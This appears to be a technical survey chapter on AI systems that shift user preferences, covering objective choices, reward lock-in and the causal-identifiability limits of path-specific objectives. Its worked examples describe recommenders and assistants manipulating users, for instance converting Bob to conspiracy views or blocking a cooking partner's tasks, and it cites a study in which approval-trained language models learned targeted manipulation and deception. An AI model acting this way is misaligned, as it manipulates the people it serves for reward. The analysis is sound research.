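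Suppose the reader's friends would bring her taste for outrage to 0.85, while the designers consider only 0.4 acceptable. If they penalise the distance between her taste and 0.4, the system can lower its penalty by counteracting her friends' influence. This is interference in the sense defined above, because doing nothing no longer gives the lowest penalty.

People may sometimes want an AI system to steer them towards a better outcome than they would reach without it. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when a person's existing path already includes harm, such as addiction. But designers who use a different baseline are steering the person towards an outcome they have chosen, and they need to justify choosing it for her.

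When several baselines seem acceptable, designers can check whether the choice between them changes what the system should show. For the first reader, gardening is the better second item whenever $q$ is below 0.6. If one baseline gives a $q$ of 0.4 and another gives 0.55, the system should show her gardening under both. If the second baseline gives 0.65 instead, the better item depends on the baseline, so someone has to choose between them.

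## Comparing objectives when preferences can be influenced

A baseline specifies how the user would have developed without the system. Designers still have to decide which of her preferences the system should serve: the ones she started with, the ones she has now, or the ones she would have had under the baseline. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in a single formal model and concluded that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

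### A model in which the evaluation changes

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process has a separate reward function for each user state $\theta$. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the user is in state $\theta_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$, and the model gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next user state. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the rating a user in state $\theta$ would give that step.

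A user can also rate steps that happen while she is in some other state. Someone sober can object in advance to a friend buying her a fifth drink, even though she will want it by then. To choose an objective, the designers have to decide which state's rating counts at each step. They still have to decide this if they treat $\theta$ as part of the world state, because they then need one reward function that depends on $\theta$. The obvious candidate uses the rating from the user's state at that step, which is already one of the eight objectives.

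The natural trajectory in this model is a probability distribution over paths $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, where $H$ is the horizon and the system follows the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. (Carroll and colleagues call it the *natural reward evolution*.) An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it changes this distribution:

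$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition is broader than a control incentive because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Changing the user's preferences doesn't increase its reward, so it has no control incentive over them. But if random behaviour happens to change them, the objective still creates an incentive for influence, because a system that succeeds at it will change them. They chose the broader definition because Farquhar and colleagues had shown, in their own simulated recommender, that side effects on preferences can be large. Carey's impact incentive is similar, but it compares the same person under the same noise, whereas this definition compares only probabilities.

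### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Whatever his current state, Bob will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step if the system shows him the content, and in his natural state if it does nothing.

| Who rates the step | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

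Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both Bobs' ratings, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

*Real-time reward* rates each step by the state Bob is in at that step. The system looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right].$$

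Recommenders trained on long-term engagement roughly maximise this, because people click according to their current state. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him the content throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. That beats doing nothing when

$$-100 + 100(H - 1) > 10H,$$

or when $H$ exceeds 20/9. With two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and every further step widens the gap by 90.

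Three other objectives avoid this. *Initial reward* uses $\theta_0$ at every step, so Bob's starting state rates everything. *Natural-shifts reward* uses the states he would probably have been in without the system:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

*Constrained real-time reward* maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that leave the natural trajectory unchanged:

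$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Without the system, Bob would stay in his natural state. Initial reward and natural-shifts reward therefore both give 30 for doing nothing over three steps and −300 for constant conspiracy content. The constraint rules out converting him, however much reward that would bring. Under all three objectives, the system leaves him alone.

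### Lock-in

The objectives give different results if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him. If the system did nothing, he would return to his natural state after one step. The scores over three steps are as follows.

| Objective | Do nothing | Show once, then stop | Show every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −80 | 10 | 300 |
| Initial reward | −300 | −100 | 300 |
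| Natural-shifts reward | −80 | 120 | −100 |
| Constrained real-time reward | −80 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Optimizing initial reward keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he would have stopped being one on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The term adapts "value lock-in", which usually refers to whole societies, to one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in one state. If Bob lost interest by chance, the system would convert him again and value that step at 100, although Bob would by then rate it at −100. Periodically asking him for his preferences again may not help, because while the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

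Under natural-shifts reward, the system shows Bob the content once more and then stops, because from the second step the content is rated by his natural self. This only works if the system keeps to its original plan. If it replans at each step from Bob's current state, he is a conspiracy theorist every time, so showing one more item always scores best and the system never stops. Carroll and colleagues' tables confirm that a system replanning this way under natural-shifts reward shows the content whenever the user is a conspiracy theorist. Replanning from the current state helped the system that had misjudged the reader's taste for gardening, but here it brings back lock-in.

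Lock-in can also involve physically getting in someone's way. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. The person can put onions into pots or carry finished dishes on plates, and doing either task makes her enjoy it more. Her taste for onions, $\theta$, ranges from 0 to 1. Delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. Suppose she initially likes only plates. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, so a person who likes onions can enjoy more of the work. Real-time reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to block the plates until she starts delivering onions. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to block the onions, even when delivering one would raise their score, because she might then want to carry fewer plates.

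The second incentive exists because initial reward judges the outcome by her old preferences while she acts on her new ones. Natural-shifts reward has a similar mismatch, so if she would have gone on liking plates without the robot, it also gives the robot a reason to keep her away from onions. Carroll and colleagues list path-specific objectives, along with their own 2022 penalty method, as similar to natural-shifts reward. But a path-specific objective also uses her default preferences to predict her actions, so the robot would gain nothing by blocking her.

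### Derek and the life of a poet

Natural-shifts reward can also push someone away from his natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he comes to dislike it and rates each further step of that life at −10.

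Without the assistant, Derek would remain ambitious, so natural-shifts reward scores every step by his ambitious preferences, which favor writing poetry. The best policy under this objective is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, which replaces the preferences the objective is meant to respect. After Derek has spent 20 steps as an unhappy poet, his own ratings total −200, but every step scores as a success under the objective. Initial reward gives the same result because his initial and natural preferences are the same.

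The assistant has no control incentive over Derek's preferences, because its score doesn't depend on what he actually comes to feel. His unhappiness is a side effect of the life his natural self wants for him. His preferences aren't stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Real-time reward did badly with Bob, but it leaves Derek as he is because it counts his unhappiness. Constrained real-time reward does the same because it forbids the change.

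Carroll and colleagues mark the policy of helping Derek as undesirable, but they say that such labels are their own judgement and that readers may disagree. People sometimes choose a demanding vocation knowing that it will make them less happy. Derek's case shows that natural-shifts reward can lead away from natural preferences, but it is less clear that this is always a fault.

### Influence that nobody objects to

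Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that permits some influence. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the user state $\theta$ rates every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\Theta$ contains every *reachable* user state, meaning every state that has some chance of occurring under at least one policy. Doing nothing always passes this test. Their full objective, ParetoUD, selects a policy that passes and that no other passing policy improves on for one state without making it worse for another.

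Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. She would prefer cooking if she became a cook and teaching if she became a teacher, but in either case, as now, she would consider staying stuck the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to persuade her to take up either career. It doesn't allow the system to influence Bob, since each conspiracy item is 110 points worse than nothing for his natural self.

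The remaining three objectives are simpler.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | What happens to natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The user at the end rates every step | The system converts him even with a horizon of one (100 against 10) | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current user rates the current step, and later steps don't count | The system leaves him alone | It keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is, and still serves clickbait |
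| Privileged reward | One chosen user state rates every step | It depends on the chosen state | Someone has to choose the state, and the system may still move the user away from it |

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it and the reply may already have swayed them. The training then rewards influence on the raters, who may not be the people who later use the chatbot. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment where the ratings came from simulated users. Further training a safety-trained model to get a thumbs-up from them raised the reward, but it also led to manipulation and deception targeted at particular users. So rewarding approval can teach a language model to manipulate, although the experiment doesn't show how real users would have responded and doesn't correspond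 exactly to any of the eight objectives.

### How much depends on the examples

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers who add value only where nobody objects risk doing almost nothing, while those who make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable risk getting them wrong.

The evidence is mainly small worked examples, which they describe as proofs that failure cases exist. One bad case shows that an objective isn't safe in every setting, but not how often it fails. Natural-shifts reward gets a bad mark in two of the five examples they tabulate, Derek's and one about clickbait. In the clickbait case, a user who never sees clickbait keeps trusting the system, and a trusting user rates clickbait above ordinary news. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait to a user who no longer trusts it.

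The two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, get no bad marks in the table. Carroll and colleagues object to them because they often recommend doing nothing. But most of the examples are meant to expose harmful influence, so doing nothing is usually an acceptable answer. A set of examples about tutors and therapists would test these two objectives much harder.

The result for real-time reward also depends on the size of the ratings. If we divide both of conspiracy-theorist Bob's ratings by five, to −20 and 20, his preferences stay the same, but converting him increases total reward only after more than 12 steps. If we divide them by ten instead, converting him never increases it. Real-time reward adds up ratings from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both the adding and the shared scale are controversial.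 We also can't rely on Bob to set the scale, because his natural self could exaggerate how much he minds conversion to protect himself, and his other self could exaggerate in return, without end.

They give another example in which the two versions of a person agree.

| Who rates the step | Doing nothing | Influencing her |
|---|---|---|
| Her original self | 5 | 0 |
| Her influenced self | 25 | 20 |

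Both selves would rather the system did nothing. But over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 25, so maximizing real-time reward means influencing her against both selves' preferences. A defender could reply that if life in the influenced state really is 20 points better, that gain should outweigh a five-point objection. Carroll and colleagues side with the two selves because they think the person should make the final judgement on how her own states compare. The defender's reply works only if the ratings share a scale, and her judgement can't establish that either.

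Changing the story behind the same numbers can reverse people's judgement of them, which is a problem for far more than eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100 and wants nudges even for times when she will be tired. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, but many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

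This assumes that the two cases have the same description. Designers could add what separates them, such as whether the change came about through false claims. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly relies on an incomplete description, but they expect that in practice nobody will manage to include everything relevant. Their model makes this harder because people in it can rate what the system does but can't directly rate a change from one user state to another. For example, Natural Bob can object to conspiracy content but not to conversion itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate such changes might capture legitimacy and autonomy better.

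### A veto for every reachable self

Unambiguous desirability lets any reachable user state rule out an option, however unlikely that state is. Suppose the system could also send Bob fact-checks, which leave him in his natural state. Natural Bob rates a fact-check at 30, and conspiracy-theorist Bob would rate it at −150. If the system can't show conspiracy content, natural Bob is the only reachable state, and fact-checks pass because 30 is more than 10. If it can, conspiracy-theorist Bob is also reachable, and fact-checks fail because −150 is less than −100. The system then can't use fact-checks to help Bob, even if it would never show him conspiracy content.

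Giving a veto only to states that are likely to occur without the system would stop the fact-checks from being blocked. But it would also remove the veto of influenced selves, which protects Derek even though it blocks help for Bob. Derek's only likely state without the system is his ambitious one, so the system could make him a poet and no state with a veto would object.

The test also protects whatever the designers count as inaction. Suppose an older recommender already shows Bob conspiracy content at every step, and the designers treat that as the default. Stopping would cut conspiracy-theorist Bob's total over three steps from 300 to −300, so he vetoes the change. The clickbait example has no do-nothing action, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had picked clickbait instead, the trusting user would have vetoed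 the news.

### Exact equality with the natural trajectory

Constrained real-time reward requires each path the user might take to have exactly the same probability as under inaction. If a user has a 10% chance of taking up politics without the system, a policy that makes it 10.1% breaks the constraint, however useful the policy is otherwise. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at the time, and existing methods pick up hunger and mood along with lasting preferences. Even serving her breakfast could therefore break the constraint, because it changes how she rates the next offer of breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a change should count as a change in her reward function, but excluding it requires a method that can distinguish hunger from lasting preferences.

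Designers could allow small departures, up to a limit they choose. That would probably deal with the 10.1% case, but they would then have to judge how much influence is too much, which the constraint was supposed to avoid.

Exact equality is also too weak in some cases, because it compares only the probabilities of different preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a teenager receives a guitar or a chess set, and without the system she would take up whichever she gets. A system that always talks her into the other hobby leaves the probability of each at one half, so it satisfies the constraint even though it reverses her interests every time. Carey's measure would detect this, because it compares her interests with and without the system under the same toss.

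The definition also has a smaller gap at the end of the horizon, because its path stops at $\theta_{H-1}$ but the last action affects $\theta_H$. In the clickbait example, a system could serve news until the final step and then switch to clickbait, earning more real-time reward without changing the listed path. Carroll and colleagues' table gives news at every step, which seems to be what they intended. Including $\theta_H$ in the path would enforce this.

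### Extensions

Later work has mostly accepted the model and tried to address what it leaves open. *Constructive Alignment* argues that requiring robustness to every preference makes alignment trivial unless designers can also evaluate preference changes. The result for Bob under ParetoUD fits this, since the only policy that survives every veto is to do nothing. The paper proposes treating influence as natural and expected, and governing it instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. This avoids an objective that permits only inaction, but designers must still make the judgements that Carroll and colleagues had hoped to sidestep.

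*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers the problem for whole societies. It argues that personalised assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer, and so fail to account for changes in the user or her society. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that their model could cover this case by letting $\theta$ stand for a group's combined preferences. The mathematics would carry over easily, but the veto would be harder to accept, because the system's actions would need approval under every set of norms it could bring about, including norms that almost nobody holds today.

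## Why the uninfluenced trajectory cannot be identified from data

The examples so far give what Bob or the reader would be like without the system. For real users, designers have to infer this from data, but some of the methods above need a quantity that cannot be determined from any amount of data.

Data *identify* a quantity if every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. If two models fit equally well but give the quantity different values, adding more users won't show which is right, because both models predict the same averages. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) points out that the question of identifiability comes before estimation, since a quantity that the assumptions leave open can't be estimated.

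Four obstacles prevent us from identifying the uninfluenced trajectory from data. Three of them are that people's preferences are hidden, recommenders chose the content in the records, and the records start too late. Better measurement and more experiments would reduce these three, but the fourth would remain even if a platform could measure everything and run any experiment.

### Hidden preferences

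Suppose the first reader chooses between one gardening item and one outrage item every day. In January she picks outrage 40% of the time, and in June 60%. If she picks in proportion to her click rates, her click rate for outrage has risen from 0.4 to 0.9.

But suppose the platform also changed its layout in the spring, so the outrage item now comes first, and the top position multiplies an item's weight by 2.25. With her original taste, outrage has a weight of 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 against 0.6 for gardening, so she again picks it 60% of the time. Both explanations fit the record exactly, although her taste changed in only one of them.

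The platform could separate these two explanations by randomising the order of the items. That wouldn't help if the change were in how she chooses. For example, she might be more tired in June and pick the most alarming headline without liking it any better. A common choice rule gives the probability that she picks one item over another as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r - r')}},$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the values of the two items to her and $\beta$ is how consistently she picks the better one. Only the product $\beta(r - r')$ affects her choices. Doubling the strength of her preference therefore has the same effect on the record as doubling her consistency.

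Even if designers know the choice rule, choices reveal only differences in value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* for people who compare two replies from a language model. Adding the same amount to the value of both replies changes no choice, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. An amount that depends on the user's state would cancel in the same way. So conspiracy-theorist Bob would make the same choices if he rated his two options at −200 and 0 instead of −100 and 100. Real-time reward favours converting him if the ratings are −100 and 100, but not if they are −200 and 0.

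Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the choice rule is known. Designers could rule out some wrong rules by checking how well they predict people's choices, but this wouldn't distinguish between the explanations above, which predict her choices equally well. For that, designers would need a separate measure of her preferences, such as what she says she wants when she has time to think, or a reason to trust the choice rule that doesn't come from the same record. Surveys only partly solve this, because her answers also depend on her mood and on how she interprets the question.

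### Content that the recommender chose

In a platform's logs, users saw different content because the recommender responded to differences between them. Suppose half the users have friends who are drawing them towards outrage. The recommender detects this and shows outrage-provoking content only to those users. Later, 80% of them have a taste for outrage, compared with 20% of the other users. Someone who simply compared the two groups would attribute the difference of 60 percentage points to the recommender, even if its content changed nobody's tastes.

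Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions that together allow designers to read causal effects from such data:

- *Consistency*: the recorded response is the one the person would give to that content.
- *Unconfoundedness*: no hidden factor affects both what people see and how they respond.
- *Positivity*: every option has some chance of appearing.

Medical expertise is one example of a hidden factor. Experts ask more specialised questions, so they get replies full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. The ratings of such replies therefore come largely from the people most inclined to like them.

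A platform has the advantage that it can record everything its own software used to choose an item, and can therefore compare users for whom those inputs were the same. But a recommender that always picks the highest-scoring item shows all of these users the same thing, so the platform cannot compare the effects of different items. It needs some random variation in its recommendations as well as complete records.

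Randomly varying a small share of recommendations is enough to estimate the effect of one item. But a trajectory depends on the whole sequence of items, and ten types of item over thirty steps allow $10^{30}$ sequences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar face a similar problem with text, since people will only rate a tiny fraction of possible replies. They assume positivity for underlying features such as length, tone and accuracy, rather than for every text. This works if the features capture everything that affects people's ratings and every combination of features occurs in the data.

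Some features nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of professional topics, which tend to get formal replies, so we may not be able to tell from the data whether people like the topics or the formality. The game company had the same problem when its players' ranking of the mace and their skill with it changed together.

Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that their network can forecast the effects of a new recommender if the data come from many different recommenders. But to get data as varied as those in their simulation, a real platform would have to give many users a much less engaging feed.

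### Records that start too late

A platform's record of a user begins when the platform starts choosing content for her. Even her first recorded choice is a response to what the platform showed her, and she may already have spent years on other platforms.

An experiment that starts today doesn't recover what users would have been like without the system. Suppose the platform showed outrage items to a group of users last year, which permanently raised their click rate on those items from 0.4 to 0.9. The platform now moves a random half of them to a gardening feed. A year later, both halves still click on outrage items at a rate of 0.9, so the experiment finds no effect. That is the correct estimate of what stopping the system now would do, but the effect relative to never having started it is 0.5.

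To answer the second question, the platform could randomise people when they first join and follow them for years. It could then measure how its own recommendations change new users, although those users would bring tastes from other platforms. For existing users, designers could assume that past influence wears off after a known time. That assumption is weakest for lasting changes in belief or taste, the changes people worry about most.

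### Two models that agree on every experiment

Even if the platform could measure beliefs directly, randomise anything and recruit as many new users as it needed, a path-specific objective could still depend on a quantity that the data don't determine.

Suppose a platform emails its users a political article. The default action $\bar a$ is to send it in the morning, and the alternative $a$ is to send it in the evening. Let $W$ be 1 if the user reads the article and 0 otherwise. Everyone who reads it believes it and nobody else does, so a user's belief is $Z = W$. The platform earns one point if she reads and believes the article, because she then shares it, so its reward is $W \times Z$.

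The designers treat belief as delicate. To score an evening email, they let her reading respond to the evening email but keep her belief as it would have been with a morning email. The path-specific value is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_a Z_{\bar a}] = \mathbb{E}[W_a W_{\bar a}],$$

which is the share of people who would read the article at either time. Consider two models of the users. In model one, the time of the email makes no difference to anyone, and half of them read it. In model two, half the users read only in the morning and half only in the evening.

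| Type of user | Reads a morning email? | Reads an evening email? | Share in model one | Share in model two | Path-specific reward for an evening email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Never reads | No | No | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Morning reader | Yes | No | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Evening reader | No | Yes | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The path-specific value is 0.5 in model one and 0 in model two, but every experiment gives the same averages in both. Whether the platform sends the email in the morning or the evening, half the users read it and the average reward is 0.5. If the platform could make everyone read it, the average reward would be 1 in both models. If it could make everyone believe the article whether or not they read it, the average reward would be 0.5 in both, since half would still read it.

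The difference can change what the system does. Suppose an evening email also saves the company 0.1 points. A morning email scores 0.5 in either model, because reading and belief both follow the default. An evening email scores 0.6 in model one and 0.1 in model two. The system should therefore send the email in the evening if model one is true and in the morning if model two is true. In either case it has no control incentive over belief, because that guarantee doesn't depend on the estimate.

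Emailing the same person in the morning one week and in the evening the next would tell the models apart if her reading habits were stable and reading left her unchanged. But once she has read and believed one article, she may treat the next one differently. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) argues more generally that observing such a quantity directly would require returning people to the state they were in before the first treatment, which is usually impossible. Such a return is least plausible for the states that path-specific objectives are meant to protect, because exposure can change them.

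The problem arises because the reward multiplies reading by belief. If the reward were $W + Z$, its path-specific average would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in both models, and two ordinary experiments would be enough to find it. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception of this kind. Recommenders don't fall under this exception, because how often someone clicks on an item depends on how well it fits her taste.

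### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues found a graphical test for when this problem arises. Call a path "counted" if the designers want the effect to travel along it. A variable $W$ is a *recanting witness* if the graph contains all three of the following:

- a counted path from the action to $W$
- a counted path from $W$ to the outcome
- another path from $W$ to the outcome that is not counted.

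The calculation then needs the value of $W$ under the actual action for one path and under the default action for the other. $W$ is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes her story. In the email example, reading is the recanting witness because it affects the reward both directly and through belief, and only the direct effect counts.

Experiments identify a path-specific effect if the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two of its variables. If there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment on those variables don't identify the effect. The proof of this also uses two models that agree on every experiment but differ on the path-specific effect. In a small worked example, the outcome has probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

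Avin and colleagues illustrate the test with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Researchers therefore can't identify how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

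Farquhar and colleagues apply the theorem to their model of users over many steps. The system's first action affects the robust state at the next step, $S_1$. That state affects later reward directly, along a path that counts, and also through the delicate state one step later, $Z_2$, along a path that doesn't count. So $S_1$ is a recanting witness. In the earlier newsletter example, $S_1$ is the reader's subscription, which brings clicks and also changes her taste.

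(Farquhar and colleagues write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is "no" such variable. The original theorem has no such negation. Their conclusion follows the original, since they give $S_1$ as an example of such a variable and say that experiments don't identify the effect.)

If there is only one step, the reward arrives before $S_1$ can affect the delicate state, so there is no recanting witness. Most long-term influence on users involves more than one step.

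Designers could avoid the witness by changing which paths count. Avin and colleagues prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action itself. In the email example, this leaves two options. If belief follows the user's actual reading, the score is the ordinary reward, so the system again gains by changing her belief. If reading also stays at its default value, every action scores 0.5, so the system has nothing to learn. A richer problem would offer less extreme options, but the designers would still have to either count some reward that passes through the delicate state or ignore some that doesn't.

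### What natural-shifts reward needs

Natural-shifts reward doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't combine two versions of the same person. It requires only the probability of each user state at each step under the baseline. A randomised group given the baseline could supply these probabilities, and a separate group using the system could show what happens under it.

In the email example, half the morning group believes the article and half the evening group reads it. The natural-shifts reward for an evening email is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both models.

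Natural-shifts reward differs from the path-specific value. Someone who always reads would share the article in either world, so her own path-specific reward is 1. Natural-shifts reward gives her 0.5, because half of the beliefs it uses come from people who never read. Designers can reduce this mismatch by comparing only people with similar histories. Statisticians made a similar substitution in medicine, giving each patient a randomly drawn value of the intermediate variable instead of the patient's own. Robins and Richardson object that this uses an existing name for a different quantity.

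Randomised groups could also test the constraint in constrained real-time reward, because it compares only probabilities. Carey's impact incentive covers cases that this constraint misses, such as the teenager's reversed hobbies. But it compares the same person in two worlds, so experiments don't identify it in general.

A platform could give a random group of new users the baseline feed for six months, survey their beliefs and tastes, and then ask them to rate items that the system had shown to others. Rating the items might change these users, but only after the platform had measured the state it needed. To follow the whole trajectory, it could survey a different random subgroup each month. This would deal with new users' exposure to this platform and with the recommender's choices, but measuring user states would still be difficult because the designers would have to interpret people's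 answers and ratings.

### Assumptions about two worlds at once

Even without a recanting witness, estimating the path-specific value depends on an assumption called *cross-world independence*. Suppose the designers want to know how often readers would click on outrage with the tastes they would have developed on a gardening feed. They can estimate how often people with each taste click on outrage, and how common each taste is after using the gardening feed. To combine the two, they must assume that the taste someone would have developed on the gardening feed carries no further information about how she would respond on the outrage feed.

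Pearl's structural models imply this because their noise terms are independent. No experiment on the feed and the readers' tastes can check it, because no reader can follow both feeds from the same starting point.

Robins and Richardson describe a case where the assumption fails and no such experiment would reveal it. The body produces a substance that lowers blood pressure, but nicotine blocks this effect. The same substance damages the arteries, but only in people exposed to the tar in smoke. It therefore affects only blood pressure in non-smokers and only the arteries in smokers, so researchers studying either group would have no reason to suspect a hidden common cause. But the nested counterfactual is how smokers would fare with the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers, and the substance affects both that blood pressure and the smokers' arteries. Loneliness might work similarly,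 if it affected which tastes people developed on a quiet feed and how often they clicked when using an angry one.

Some critics argue that a theory isn't scientific if it makes predictions that no experiment could refute. Robins and Richardson report this objection without fully endorsing it. They reply that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than it looks, because the experiments that would test ordinary causal claims are often unethical or infeasible. These experiments also rest on untestable assumptions, for example that the intervention changes only what researchers meant it to change.

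A nested counterfactual can sometimes become testable if researchers split the action into parts. Pearl's example is a cigarette without nicotine. If nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure, then smokers of the new cigarette would have the blood pressure of non-smokers. A trial could then compare their rate of heart attacks with the predicted rate. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a general theory that makes such questions testable in future trials.

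A platform could try to split an outrage item into its topic and its angry tone. If only the tone changed people's tastes, and only the topic affected clicks among people with the same tastes, then clicks on calm articles about the same topics would show how people would click if their tastes hadn't changed. These assumptions seem unlikely to hold exactly, because people probably click on the tone too. Robins and Richardson also show that when there is a recanting witness, splitting the action identifies a different effect from the original one. In that effect, the same part of the action sets the witness's value along all its paths.

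Designers can still get an answer if they make further assumptions about how the same person would behave in both worlds. Robins and Richardson discuss two such assumptions. If reading in the morning and reading in the evening are independent for each person, the value in the email example is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If people instead keep their rank, so that those most inclined to read in the morning are also the most inclined to read in the evening, the value is 0.5, as in model one. Both assumptions fit the data equally well, and Robins and Richardson advise against "blithely adopting" either just to get an answer.

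Researchers are still looking for weaker assumptions. *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (Lai, Yu and Huang, 2025) describes the traditional assumption as demanding and discusses two alternatives: redefining the effect in terms of interventions, and setting conditions under which its components are separable.

### Bounds

Instead of making an untestable assumption, designers can work out the range of values that the data allow. In the email example, let $p$ be the share of people who read an evening email and $q$ the share who read a morning email. The share who would read at either time must satisfy

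$$\max(0,\, p + q - 1) \leq \mathbb{E}[W_a W_{\bar a}] \leq \min(p, q).$$

With $p = q = 0.5$, the range is 0 to 0.5, and the two models are at its ends. If 95% read in the evening and 90% in the morning, the range is only 0.85 to 0.9. Information about the users can also narrow the range. If a platform knew who worked night shifts, it could calculate the bounds separately for people with similar schedules.

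Robins and Richardson derive bounds for the one-step case without cross-world independence, when all the variables have two values. Let $p_1$ be the share of readers who would have a taste for outrage under the default and $p_0$ the share who wouldn't. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the click rates on outrage of people with and without that taste in a group shown outrage. The click rate on outrage with default tastes lies between

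$$\max(0, p_0 + c_0 - 1) + \max(0, p_1 + c_1 - 1)$$

and

$$\min(p_0, c_0) + \min(p_1, c_1).$$

Suppose $c_1$ is 0.9 and $c_0$ is 0.4, and gardening items get 0.6 clicks whatever the reader's taste.

| Share with a taste for outrage under the default | Click rate on outrage, assuming cross-world independence | Range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

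If half the readers would have the taste anyway, outrage looks slightly better than gardening under the independence assumption, but the range extends above and below 0.6, so gardening could be better if the assumption is false. If only a tenth would have it, the whole range is below 0.6, so gardening is better whether or not the assumption holds.

These bounds still require the platform to measure tastes and to rule out hidden factors that affect both taste and clicks within each group, and they cover only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that milder assumptions could sometimes bound the effect over several steps, but they don't derive such bounds. The ranges would probably widen with each step, because each additional witness adds another unknown relation between the two worlds.

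### Language models as simulated users

A designer can simulate both worlds by asking a language model to play a user, showing it one feed, then resetting it and showing it another. Farquhar and colleagues point out that path-specific effects are identifiable in a simulator, where designers can assume the necessary independence. But identifying an effect in a simulator doesn't establish that it holds for people.

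The email example shows how arbitrary the result can be. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a program then uses random numbers to pick one. Suppose a simulated user reads the email if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, whatever the time of day.

| Random numbers in the two runs | Share of simulated users who read both times |
|---|---|
| The same number $u$ in both | 0.5 |
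| A fresh number in each | 0.25 |
| $u$ in one and $1 - u$ in the other | 0 |

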